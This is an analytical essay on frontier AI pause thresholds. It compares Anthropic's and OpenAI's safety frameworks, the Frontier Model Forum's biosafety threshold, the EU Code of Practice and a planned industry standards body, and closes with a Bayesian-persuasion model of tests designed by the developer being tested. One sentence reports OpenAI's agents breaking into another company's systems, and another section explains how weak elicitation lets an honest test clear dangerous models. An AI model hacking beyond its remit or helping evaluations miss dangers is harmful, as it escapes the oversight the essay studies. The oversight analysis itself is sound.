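In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an "emerging industry consensus" on one biosafety threshold. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps "individuals or groups" with little scientific training to "obtain, produce, or deploy" biological threats, compared with other available resources.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 is the closest match to the Forum's threshold among the six members' texts. Its threshold was a model's ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups" who have only a basic technical education in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. No other member used that set of verbs. OpenAI wrote of creating threats, Microsoft of developing and delivering them, and Amazon of producing and deploying a weapon. The Forum openly cited its sources, linking to all six frameworks in its footnotes.

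The Forum's sentence omits most of the details that would help someone run a test. Anthropic had specified that the attackers have funding and up to a year, and that testers compare full access to the model with the online resources of 2023. These details define the control group and the time allowed, so a tester could build a trial from them. The Forum's phrase "other available resources" could mean a library in 2023 or a rival's chatbot released last week. Four of the six companies had no baseline year, and a sentence meant to describe all six could include only what they shared. This is enough to explain the omissions, but a regulator who adopted the consensus wording would get a vaguer rule than the one Anthropic had already written for itself.

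Amazon's and Meta's thresholds contributed another element, whether novices can carry out the work "reliably" or "consistently", which the Forum called real-world feasibility. This brings the measure closer to actual danger, because many steps must go right to produce a weapon. It can also make the threshold harder to reach. If one novice in five succeeds with a model's help, the model isn't reliable, yet five determined groups would on average produce one success.

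On testing, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence. It lists five abilities to examine:

- generating or assessing ideas for a biological threat
- helping to acquire materials and equipment
- helping to design and formulate a weapon
- helping to release it
- carrying out biological research autonomously

It matches these to methods, such as uplift trials for questions about helping non-experts and laboratory-style tasks for autonomous research. But it says that no single evaluation is likely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination would. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had similarly replaced tests specified in advance with a broader argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. There is a good scientific case for this, because one test can easily mislead, but it means that no particular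 result would oblige anyone to stop under a halt rule.

The Forum says developers should use its biological threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, because information alone may not get a novice past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory. It doesn't present the threshold as a pause threshold. It also concedes that "significant" is ambiguous and that this subjectivity makes companies' results hard to compare.

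Risk management in industries such as nuclear engineering usually uses probabilities, often drawn from records of component failures. The Frontier Model Forum says that risk estimates in frontier AI are more qualitative, and that any numbers tend to come from experts' judgement. It also acknowledges that developers have no common quantitative definition of severe harm. Its example of large economic damage is "tens of billions of dollars", at least ten times the billion-dollar figure in California's law.

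### Two kinds of threshold and two baselines

The Forum's taxonomy report describes two thresholds that apply in sequence. A model crosses the enabling capability threshold when it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. The acceptable training or deployment threshold then determines whether the company may release the model, or train it further, once the safeguards are in place. Only this second threshold can produce a halt, and it depends on how much risk remains given the model's ability, the strength of the safeguards and society's capacity to cope with an attack.

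Companies choose between two baselines. With a fixed historical baseline, the company compares its model with what people could do at a set date, such as 2023, regardless of what has happened since. The marginal-risk baseline changes as other companies release new models.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Suppose a standard requires a halt when a model raises novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points, and that 10% succeed with the resources of 2023. One company's model brings the rate to 26%, a rise of 16 points, so the company must stop. Then a rival releases a comparable model with which 25% succeed. Measured against what is now available, the first company's model adds only one point and does not require a halt, although neither the model nor the novices have changed. If the rival withdraws its model, the first company's model adds 16 points again.

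The same arithmetic applies to an invented series of four releases by different companies:

| Release | Novices who succeed | Rise since 2023 | Rise since previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Second | 26% | 16 points | 8 points |
| Third | 34% | 24 points | 8 points |
| Fourth | 42% | 32 points | 8 points |

The fixed baseline stops the second model, while the marginal baseline stops none, even though the success rate has more than quadrupled. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and warns that an irresponsible company could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

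Its objections to a fixed baseline are that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a company holding to an old standard could fall behind less careful rivals. The second objection has some merit when one company is deciding for itself, because withholding a dangerous model protects few people if a rival's equally dangerous model stays on the market. But it doesn't apply to a rule that halts every developer, since that rule would stop the rival too. An industry-wide standard that used the marginal baseline would therefore keep an exemption that was no longer justified.

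By mid-2025, the marginal baseline had already spread to several members' frameworks. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared their models with currently available tools. Anthropic and OpenAI used a fixed year, 2023 and 2021 respectively, as the baseline for the capability threshold that starts an assessment. But they let rivals' behaviour affect which safeguards they would then require, so the baseline could still move for the threshold that could lead to a halt.

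OpenAI's clause allowed it to relax its requirements only if another company had verifiably released a model with similar abilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI also had to "rigorously confirm" that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's clause was broader in one respect, since it could apply when a rival was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also promised to remain more conservative than that rival. If the two companies invoked their clauses against each other, they couldn't both keep that promise, which might limit how far they relaxed their safeguards in response to each other but would do little to restrain a third company that had made no such promise.

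The taxonomy report leaves the choice of baseline open and suggests that harmonised industry practice would help. It also says that public discussion and suitable governance structures are needed to decide how much risk is acceptable in exchange for AI's benefits. The developers' own association thus disclaims the authority to set a cut-off, at least on that question.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exceptions grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor recklessly heading for global catastrophe. The October 2024 version also let it do so if any other developer was about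 to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. This made a pause less likely well before the better-known changes of 2026.

Anthropic's two revisions in spring 2025 made a halt more likely in one way and less likely in two others. In March Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, which gave it another possible reason to strengthen safeguards or halt. It also dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching it, because capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This made a halt somewhat less likely, since fewer tests that could trigger one would be set in advance. In May it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from many users getting round the safeguards, and much less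 from a few employees stealing the model. This change made the required security easier to achieve, and so made a halt less likely.

Even after those changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Its removal was the largest change in either company's framework, and it made a halt less likely.

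Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a further justification, that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause. If that is right, a strict consequence can distort the measurement whenever the developer also judges the result. Two possible remedies are to remove the consequence or to have someone else judge the result.

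The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic keeps its existing biological safeguards, but the requirement for a "strong argument" that its products won't make catastrophe significantly more likely is now an industry-wide recommendation. Promises to delay remain in an appendix and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a separate threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it will delay the model until it has a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if every relevant competitor can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither promise covers a model that could help build a biological weapon but couldn't greatly accelerate AI research.

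Version 3.0 also introduced checks that could favour caution. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive needs the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The policy also commits Anthropic to acknowledge a high absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite fairly favourably, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest policy to a pledge it wouldn't keep. They still thought the change made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

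Anthropic soon made further revisions. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of its risk reports, which makes an unwelcome finding slightly more likely to surface. In May it revised the threshold for new biological weapons so that it would "better track the threat model of concern", which doesn't make clear whether the threshold rose or fell. In July it committed to disclosing when it redacts a public report, but it now guarantees the full version to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff. It said some information needed tighter protection as the company grew.

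The threshold for automated AI research changed most often. Until February 2026, Anthropic had two such thresholds. The lower one covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and crossing it required the company to argue in writing that it had mitigated the risks. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy kept only a threshold equivalent to the higher one, which AI would cross by compressing two years of progress into one.

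In April Anthropic specified that its threshold meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. The company called the edit a clarification, but the edit ruled out the reading that a model would probably meet sooner. The July version added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed level or slowed. Anthropic said that the threshold should capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, and that other factors could keep offsetting AI's contribution. Both changes narrowed the situations in which the company would have to act.

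METR soon applied the threshold in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Because 1.97 is so close to two, a small change in the definition could decide whether the threshold counts as crossed.

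On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It was still "evaluating the implications". The measures the policy lists for the company in this situation include security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and outside review, but not a halt. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the delay was meant to give the company time to develop new protections, and Amodei could extend it if progress by January didn't satisfy the company.

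### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's April 2025 version reduced the framework's four risk levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, to the top two. This probably had little effect on halts because, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, everyone had already accepted the release of Medium-risk models. He still thought the lower levels useful for seeing how fast models were approaching the upper ones. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, which took away one ground for stopping. The old Critical level had covered content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that ran against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm, a reason Mowshowitz found unconvincing.

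OpenAI also had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, the top level of its scale, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time. This gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical capability for cyberattacks in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The breach was a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

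On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the reading. Its *Path to Astra* said that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Mowshowitz read the original scale as meaning that a developer should stop training a Critical model and ideally roll it back. OpenAI instead strengthened its safeguards for the model's release, and was still doing so as the product arrived.

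OpenAI then moved in a stricter direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's reason was that AI had entered a new era. Under such a rule, a run would stop by default until someone had made the case for continuing, which would make halts more likely. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework to formalise the practice.

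### Origin, direction and motive

The comparison is good evidence that the Forum's biosafety threshold came from Anthropic's. Anthropic's wording came first, the Forum's is very close to it, and the Forum cites Anthropic's document. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, and say that such frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, through its code of practice, the EU's AI Act.

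Similar wording can still have an older common source. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already lists developing, producing and acquiring such weapons. The Forum also consulted academics and officials and cited independent research on biological risk, and METR's primer was among the founding documents. The comparison shows that companies wrote down the version that spread, but not that they were the first to have every idea in it.

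Companies also borrow from laws. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, a proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) took its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53. It also proposed covering models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure, if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. That would cover more models than SB 53 does, which is evidence that companies don't always weaken the rules.

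The voluntary frameworks also do not have to be the documents that legally bind companies. Anthropic deals with statutory requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May for the Californian and European rules, drawing on the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework. A company's promise to halt may therefore be unenforceable in California if it appears only in the voluntary framework.

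According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed that developers show adequate safeguards at each of a series of agreed limits before they go further. It has published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time, and suggests using perplexity among other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit. The proposal does not specify the limits. If other developers adopt it, OpenAI will have supplied both the structure of the shared rule and one of the measures used to apply it.

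Most revisions to halt and threshold clauses since the start of 2025 made a halt less likely, and the largest clearly did. The exceptions are mainly new duties to document, disclose or submit to review. This pattern in two companies' policies doesn't establish that shared standards have moved the same way.

We can't tell from the texts why the companies made these changes. Anthropic replaced its lower research threshold two weeks after saying that it was hard to rule out. A company would do that whether it was trying to avoid an inconvenient obligation or had discovered that its threshold was too subjective to measure, and the wording would be identical either way. Stated reasons help only a little, because a company with a commercial motive would also have a safety argument to publish.

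Disclosures that could hurt a company are no easier to interpret. In November, days before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced in its prospectus that it had met its threshold. The timing could make this look candid, but a company can face penalties under securities law for leaving a material risk out of its prospectus.

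## Two cases of rule-writing: the EU Code of Practice and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic and OpenAI could revise their own frameworks without anyone else's consent, but rules for every frontier developer need wider agreement. Two recent attempts to write such rules took very different approaches. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice for the AI Act and published it in July 2025. In the United States, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, since an attempt to create one with the government stalled in the summer of 2026.

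### Who drafted the European code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a stopgap, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, before any harmonised standard for them was ready. Article 56 of the act provides for codes that companies may sign and use to show that they comply. Signing brings no presumption of conformity, and the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold determines which companies the chapter covers, but not when they must stop.

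Thirteen independent experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Three of the groups worked on safety and security, led by AI researcher Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organised the work. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and public authorities signed up to take part. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text came out on 10 July, more than two months after the act's deadline.

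So no frontier developer drafted the code, but developers had more access to the experts than most participants did. Everyone could send written comments and attend plenary meetings. The Commission announced at the outset that model providers, as the code's main addressees, would also have separate workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting, and that the other participants would get minutes.

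Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that counted the members of JTC 21, objected to this arrangement in *Coded for privileged access* (2025), which it published with the German group LobbyControl. They said companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could argue their case directly to the drafters, while others often had to type questions into an online tool and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They also said the companies had used their access to weaken the text.

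The Commission replied that all participants had had the same opportunities to contribute. That fairly describes the written comments, but it is hard to reconcile with workshops reserved for providers. Article 56 of the act is a better defence. It says that the AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academics and others "may support the process". So the legislature had already given providers a more central role, since they would have to implement the code.

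In the notes accompanying their drafts, the chairs defended the text as the work of independent experts who had considered comments from all sides. Independence makes it harder for a company to dictate a clause, but it does less to reduce the experts' reliance on developers for technical knowledge. An expert who has never run a large evaluation needs someone with that experience to explain what is feasible, and that person usually works for a developer.

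Providers also had leverage that didn't depend on access. The code is voluntary and the Commission needed signatures, so a company that could credibly refuse to sign might get concessions without attending any workshops. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the company would not sign the draft as it stood, and Google's Kent Walker also criticised it publicly. Meta never signed, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code.

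### What changed between the drafts

The drafts of the code are public, unlike JTC 21's working documents, so anyone can check how the code changed. Some clauses became stricter and others became laxer.

Every version of the Code left companies to decide how much risk was too much, and none of the drafts put a number on acceptable risk. The first draft, an outline with many open questions, asked companies to define tiers of severity, including the point at which they would consider a risk intolerable without safeguards. By the third draft, companies had to write down acceptance criteria in advance and then compare their test results with them. The final text keeps that sequence.

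The wording on halting became somewhat firmer. In the third draft, companies promised to use the comparison with their criteria to "inform" the decision whether to proceed. In the final text, they promise to proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. The final wording therefore rules out considering an unacceptable result and going ahead for other reasons, which the earlier wording allowed.

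By contrast, the final Code narrowed the requirement for outside evaluation. The first draft called for independent experts to assess risks and safeguards, but left much of the detail open. The third draft made this a separate commitment, requiring companies to obtain an independent assessment of a model's systemic risk before release unless the model was sufficiently safe. The final text puts the duty in an appendix and limits it to model evaluations. This matters for a halt because outside evaluators would give the company a score to interpret rather than judge for themselves whether the risk is too high.

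The final text also has two exemptions from outside evaluation. One is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment. The other applies when a company has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption has a reasonable basis, since few organisations can test for biological dangers, but the company decides who counts as qualified, at least until the AI Office objects.

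The list of risks changed as well, and with it the possible grounds for a halt. The early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess, and the third moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. The final code makes four risks compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
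- harmful manipulation

Companies must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but a risk outside these four is subject to the acceptance test only if the company identifies it.

Campaigners took changes like these as proof of industry's influence. The timing is consistent with that view, since the changes followed months of complaints from companies. However, many safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on the most severe harms, and several of the drafters came from that field. As with the companies' own frameworks, the motive isn't clear from the texts, and minutes of the provider workshops would help only if they recorded who asked for what.

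### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Under the final text, the company sets its own acceptance criteria. For each systemic risk, it must normally define measurable tiers, describe them in terms of what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must explain why its criteria are appropriate and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. This structure closely resembles that of the safety frameworks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had.

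The code requires an appropriate safety margin but doesn't give its size, which can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a company sets its limit at a threefold rise in novices' success at a laboratory procedure, and its model produces the 2.6-fold rise of the invented trial. A 20% margin lowers the working limit to 2.4-fold, so the company must hold the model back or add safeguards. A 10% margin lowers it only to 2.7-fold, and the model passes.

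If the risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before proceeding, and the code mentions withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as ways to do so. This duty to halt covers development as well as release. A signatory has therefore promised more than the Commission could order under the act, whose strongest measures concern the European market.

The AI Office receives each company's full framework within five working days of its adoption, and a report on each model, normally by the time of release. If the criteria look lax, it can tell the company that they are not appropriate or that the justification is inadequate. If the company disagrees, the office has to rely on the act, which lets it demand documents, evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and ask the company to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. A company that refuses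 can face a fine.

None of these powers depends on the company's own criteria, so a lenient tier gives a dangerous model no legal protection. But it does shift work to the office. The office can't point to a number in the code that the company has exceeded, so it must build its own case that the risk is serious, probably using test results from the company, and it may have to do so after the model is on sale.

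### The American plan and the federal version that stalled

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a proposal for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that he modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under a federal agency's supervision. The new body would test the most powerful models before release. According to The Straits Times, Hassabis wrote that funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because large-scale testing requires top engineers and a lot of computing power.

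Hassabis openly accepted industry funding as a drawback of the design, and the federal supervisor was the part that could offset it. The plan no longer includes that supervisor. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create the body failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

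Accounts differ on why it failed. *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of the American reporting, cites a lack of industry consensus and a shift in government priorities. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a fuller Chinese account, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg reportedly also advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

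Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for a supervised body. If the account blaming Zuckerberg and Huang is right, Meta, a rival developer, and Nvidia, the industry's main chip supplier, helped to prevent it. That would make this the clearest example so far of companies influencing who would write a threshold. But the people who described the executive order's failure did so anonymously, and an order can fail for many reasons in an administration that already dislikes regulation.

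According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government intervened further. If it intervenes later, officials will already have an industry text to consider, as JTC 21 did with ISO/IEC 42001.

### What the Standards Authority would do

Few details of the plan are on the record. Hassabis published his proposal under his own name, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, confirmed in mid-September that the three companies had been in contact for weeks about safety, including a shared standards body. The body's name, timetable, functions and possible leaders all come from unnamed sources who spoke to one news outlet.

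The Information's earlier article, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, reported that the talks began before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Its later article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, reported a target of launching the body at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight. Stan repeated the report without verifying it.

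According to 李's summary, the Standards Authority would:

- set the standards and benchmarks that decide which models need assessment
- support outside testing of models before deployment
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made
- accredit independent auditors

The listed functions include no power to stop a model, and Stan notes that the body's enforcement powers remain undefined. Several of the functions could still affect whether a model is paused. The benchmark for deciding which models need assessment matters because a model that falls below it never takes the test that might require a pause. If the benchmark were based on the number of computing operations used in training, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would need assessment if the line were at the AI Act's 10^25,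 but not if it were at the 10^26 in California's SB 53.

Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Starting with willing participants could be sensible, but it could also let three companies settle the tests before their competitors have a say. The membership rules are undecided, and people in the industry worry that the body will raise a barrier to entry, especially for open models. 财联社 also reports that analysts are concerned compliance costs could keep smaller laboratories out.

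Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had made a sharper version of this complaint two weeks earlier. The Straits Times reported that he accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Gomez competes with these companies, and his charge concerns a different harm from the one that matters most for a pause threshold. A cartel would want standards that are expensive to meet, which might make them strict, whereas a company trying to avoid a halt would want a test its own models pass. A standard could serve both aims by requiring costly procedures and setting a lenient cut-off.

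Accrediting auditors would give the body a less visible kind of influence. Whoever grants an accreditation can normally withdraw it, so an audit firm that reached unwelcome conclusions could lose business through a decision by an organisation that the audited companies founded. This risk would be smaller if the accreditors had secure funding and the companies had no vote on individual firms, but the reports don't describe either safeguard.

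#### Running the tests, and the government's testing centre

The working group disagrees about whether the Standards Authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this work. 李 reports that some members doubt that CAISI has the resources for the increasingly complex tests frontier models need, and that they want to supplement its work with more evaluations. How the two bodies would divide the work, and whether they would duplicate each other, is unsettled.

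If the Standards Authority ran the tests, an organisation created by developers would write the procedure, carry it out and report the result. If CAISI ran them to the Authority's standard, a government agency would produce the result but would not control the procedure, including how much elicitation to attempt. CAISI testing would therefore remove some opportunities for leniency, mainly careless or selective testing, but not any leniency in the standard itself. To be a real check, CAISI would have to be free to run tests that the standard doesn't include.

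#### Possible leaders

The group has discussed several people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, and 李 lists four: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. The companies have reportedly approached Krishnan about running the body. He left the White House in June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to 财联社. Some of the others had not been formally approached by late September, and it was unclear how many were still under consideration.

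The names for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Either would bring more experience of testing models than most standards committees have. Each also has a tie that the body would have to deal with, because METR might want accreditation as an evaluator and the OpenAI Foundation is connected to a company whose models the body would assess. The scientific adviser may matter more to a pause threshold than the chief executive, because the adviser would probably have more say over the baseline and the amount of elicitation.

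Not everyone thinks the appointments will matter much. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, and that this may not solve the problem.

### The White House accord

Five days after the report on the Standards Authority, both sides of the argument about it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

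The accord is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which can make it look like two agreements. Duball uses that name in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* for the text that the companies signed on 29 September, and describes the same signatories and the same four points. The name then appeared in October commentary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but said that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

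The accord's four layers of control include monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into other systems. If internal or external checks find a problem, the board committee should see that the company fixes it, according to Mascellino. This is the closest the accord comes to a consequence, and the company doesn't have to stop while it works on a fix.

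The White House also did not announce any means of enforcement. According to Duball, Trump told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into these complex models, although the accord calls for an outside auditor. Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start, but according to Basu, Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. The text is compatible with either view, since it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

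### How the processes compare

| | EU Code of Practice | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the draft | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | A working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Unclear from press accounts |
| Who could reject it | The Commission; each company by not signing | The founding companies; others perhaps by staying out | The White House; each company by not signing |
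| What outsiders could see | Three drafts and the final text, but not everything said in provider workshops | Press reports from unnamed sources | The final text |
| Numerical limit on danger | None | None reported | None |
| Duty to halt | Yes, if risk is unacceptable under the company's own criteria | None reported | None |

The Commission had to judge whether the code was adequate, and the AI Act allowed it to reject an inadequate code and impose common rules instead. The experts and the companies knew this during the drafting, so a provider that pushed for an empty code risked binding rules that it had less chance to shape. The planned Standards Authority faces no comparable threat while the White House prefers self-regulation. Congress or a later administration could change that, which gives the founders some reason to write standards that an outsider would find credible.

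Outsiders can also see much less of the American process. The earlier comparison of the code's drafts, including the shift from outside risk assessments to outside evaluations, was possible only because the experts published unfinished versions. Nobody outside the three companies' working group can make such a comparison for the Standards Authority. The American government has been even less open about the voluntary framework for frontier models that it agreed on with leading developers in August. It kept the text private, to the displeasure of smaller laboratories, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

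The EU Code of Practice leaves the central choice, how much risk is acceptable, to each developer, even though independent experts wrote it, hundreds of critics read the published drafts, and a public authority could have rejected it. Company pressure may explain part of this. Another part is probably that nobody had a defensible number to offer, and the Standards Authority would face the same problem no matter who ran it.

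## Formal models of a test designed by the party being tested

Suppose an authority had a defensible number for acceptable risk and left only the design of the test to developers. Economists have studied this arrangement in general terms, mostly with prosecutors, drug companies and sellers in mind. In their models, whoever designs the test can change how often it leads to a halt, even if everyone reports honestly and the authority reasons perfectly. These models can show what AI developers would gain by designing tests this way and which rule changes would remove that gain, but not whether developers actually do it.

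### An honest test that favours its designer

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both believe there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order, but the law makes him report the full outcome. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, so the conviction rate rises to 60%.

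The same reasoning applies to a pause threshold. Suppose the authority and the developer both believe that 30% of new models are dangerous, and the authority halts any model whose probability of being dangerous is above 10%. The authority would halt every model if there were no test, and 30% of them if the test were perfect.

The developer instead chooses a test that clears every safe model and a fraction *x* of the dangerous ones. The test then clears 0.7 + 0.3*x* of all models, of which 0.3*x* are dangerous. The developer wants *x* to be as large as possible, but the authority lets cleared models proceed only if at most 10% of them are dangerous. The limit is therefore:

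0.3*x* / (0.7 + 0.3*x*) = 0.1

0.3*x* = 0.07 + 0.03*x*

*x* = 0.07 / 0.27 = 0.259

So the test clears 25.9% of dangerous models and 77.8% of all models (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.259). The share of models halted falls from 30% to 22.2%. Out of 1,000 models, the authority allows 700 safe ones and 78 dangerous ones to proceed.

The developer publishes the design of the test, including the share of dangerous models it misses, and reports every result truthfully. The authority updates its beliefs correctly and never clears a model that exceeds the authority's own limit. A law against false statements, such as the provision in California's SB 53, would not help, because nobody makes any.

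In practice, weak elicitation could make a test miss dangerous models. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest thinking of the designer as starting with the most informative test available and deciding how much of its information to discard. A developer that has passed a less informative test has no reason to run a better one, since further evidence could only hurt its case.

The authority gains nothing from this test. With a 10% limit, it is indifferent between clearing and halting a group of models when one in ten is dangerous. If clearing a safe model counts as +1, clearing a dangerous one must therefore count as −9. The 700 safe models add 700 and the 77.8 dangerous ones subtract 700, so the total is zero, the same as if the authority had halted everything without a test. A perfect test would have been worth +700.

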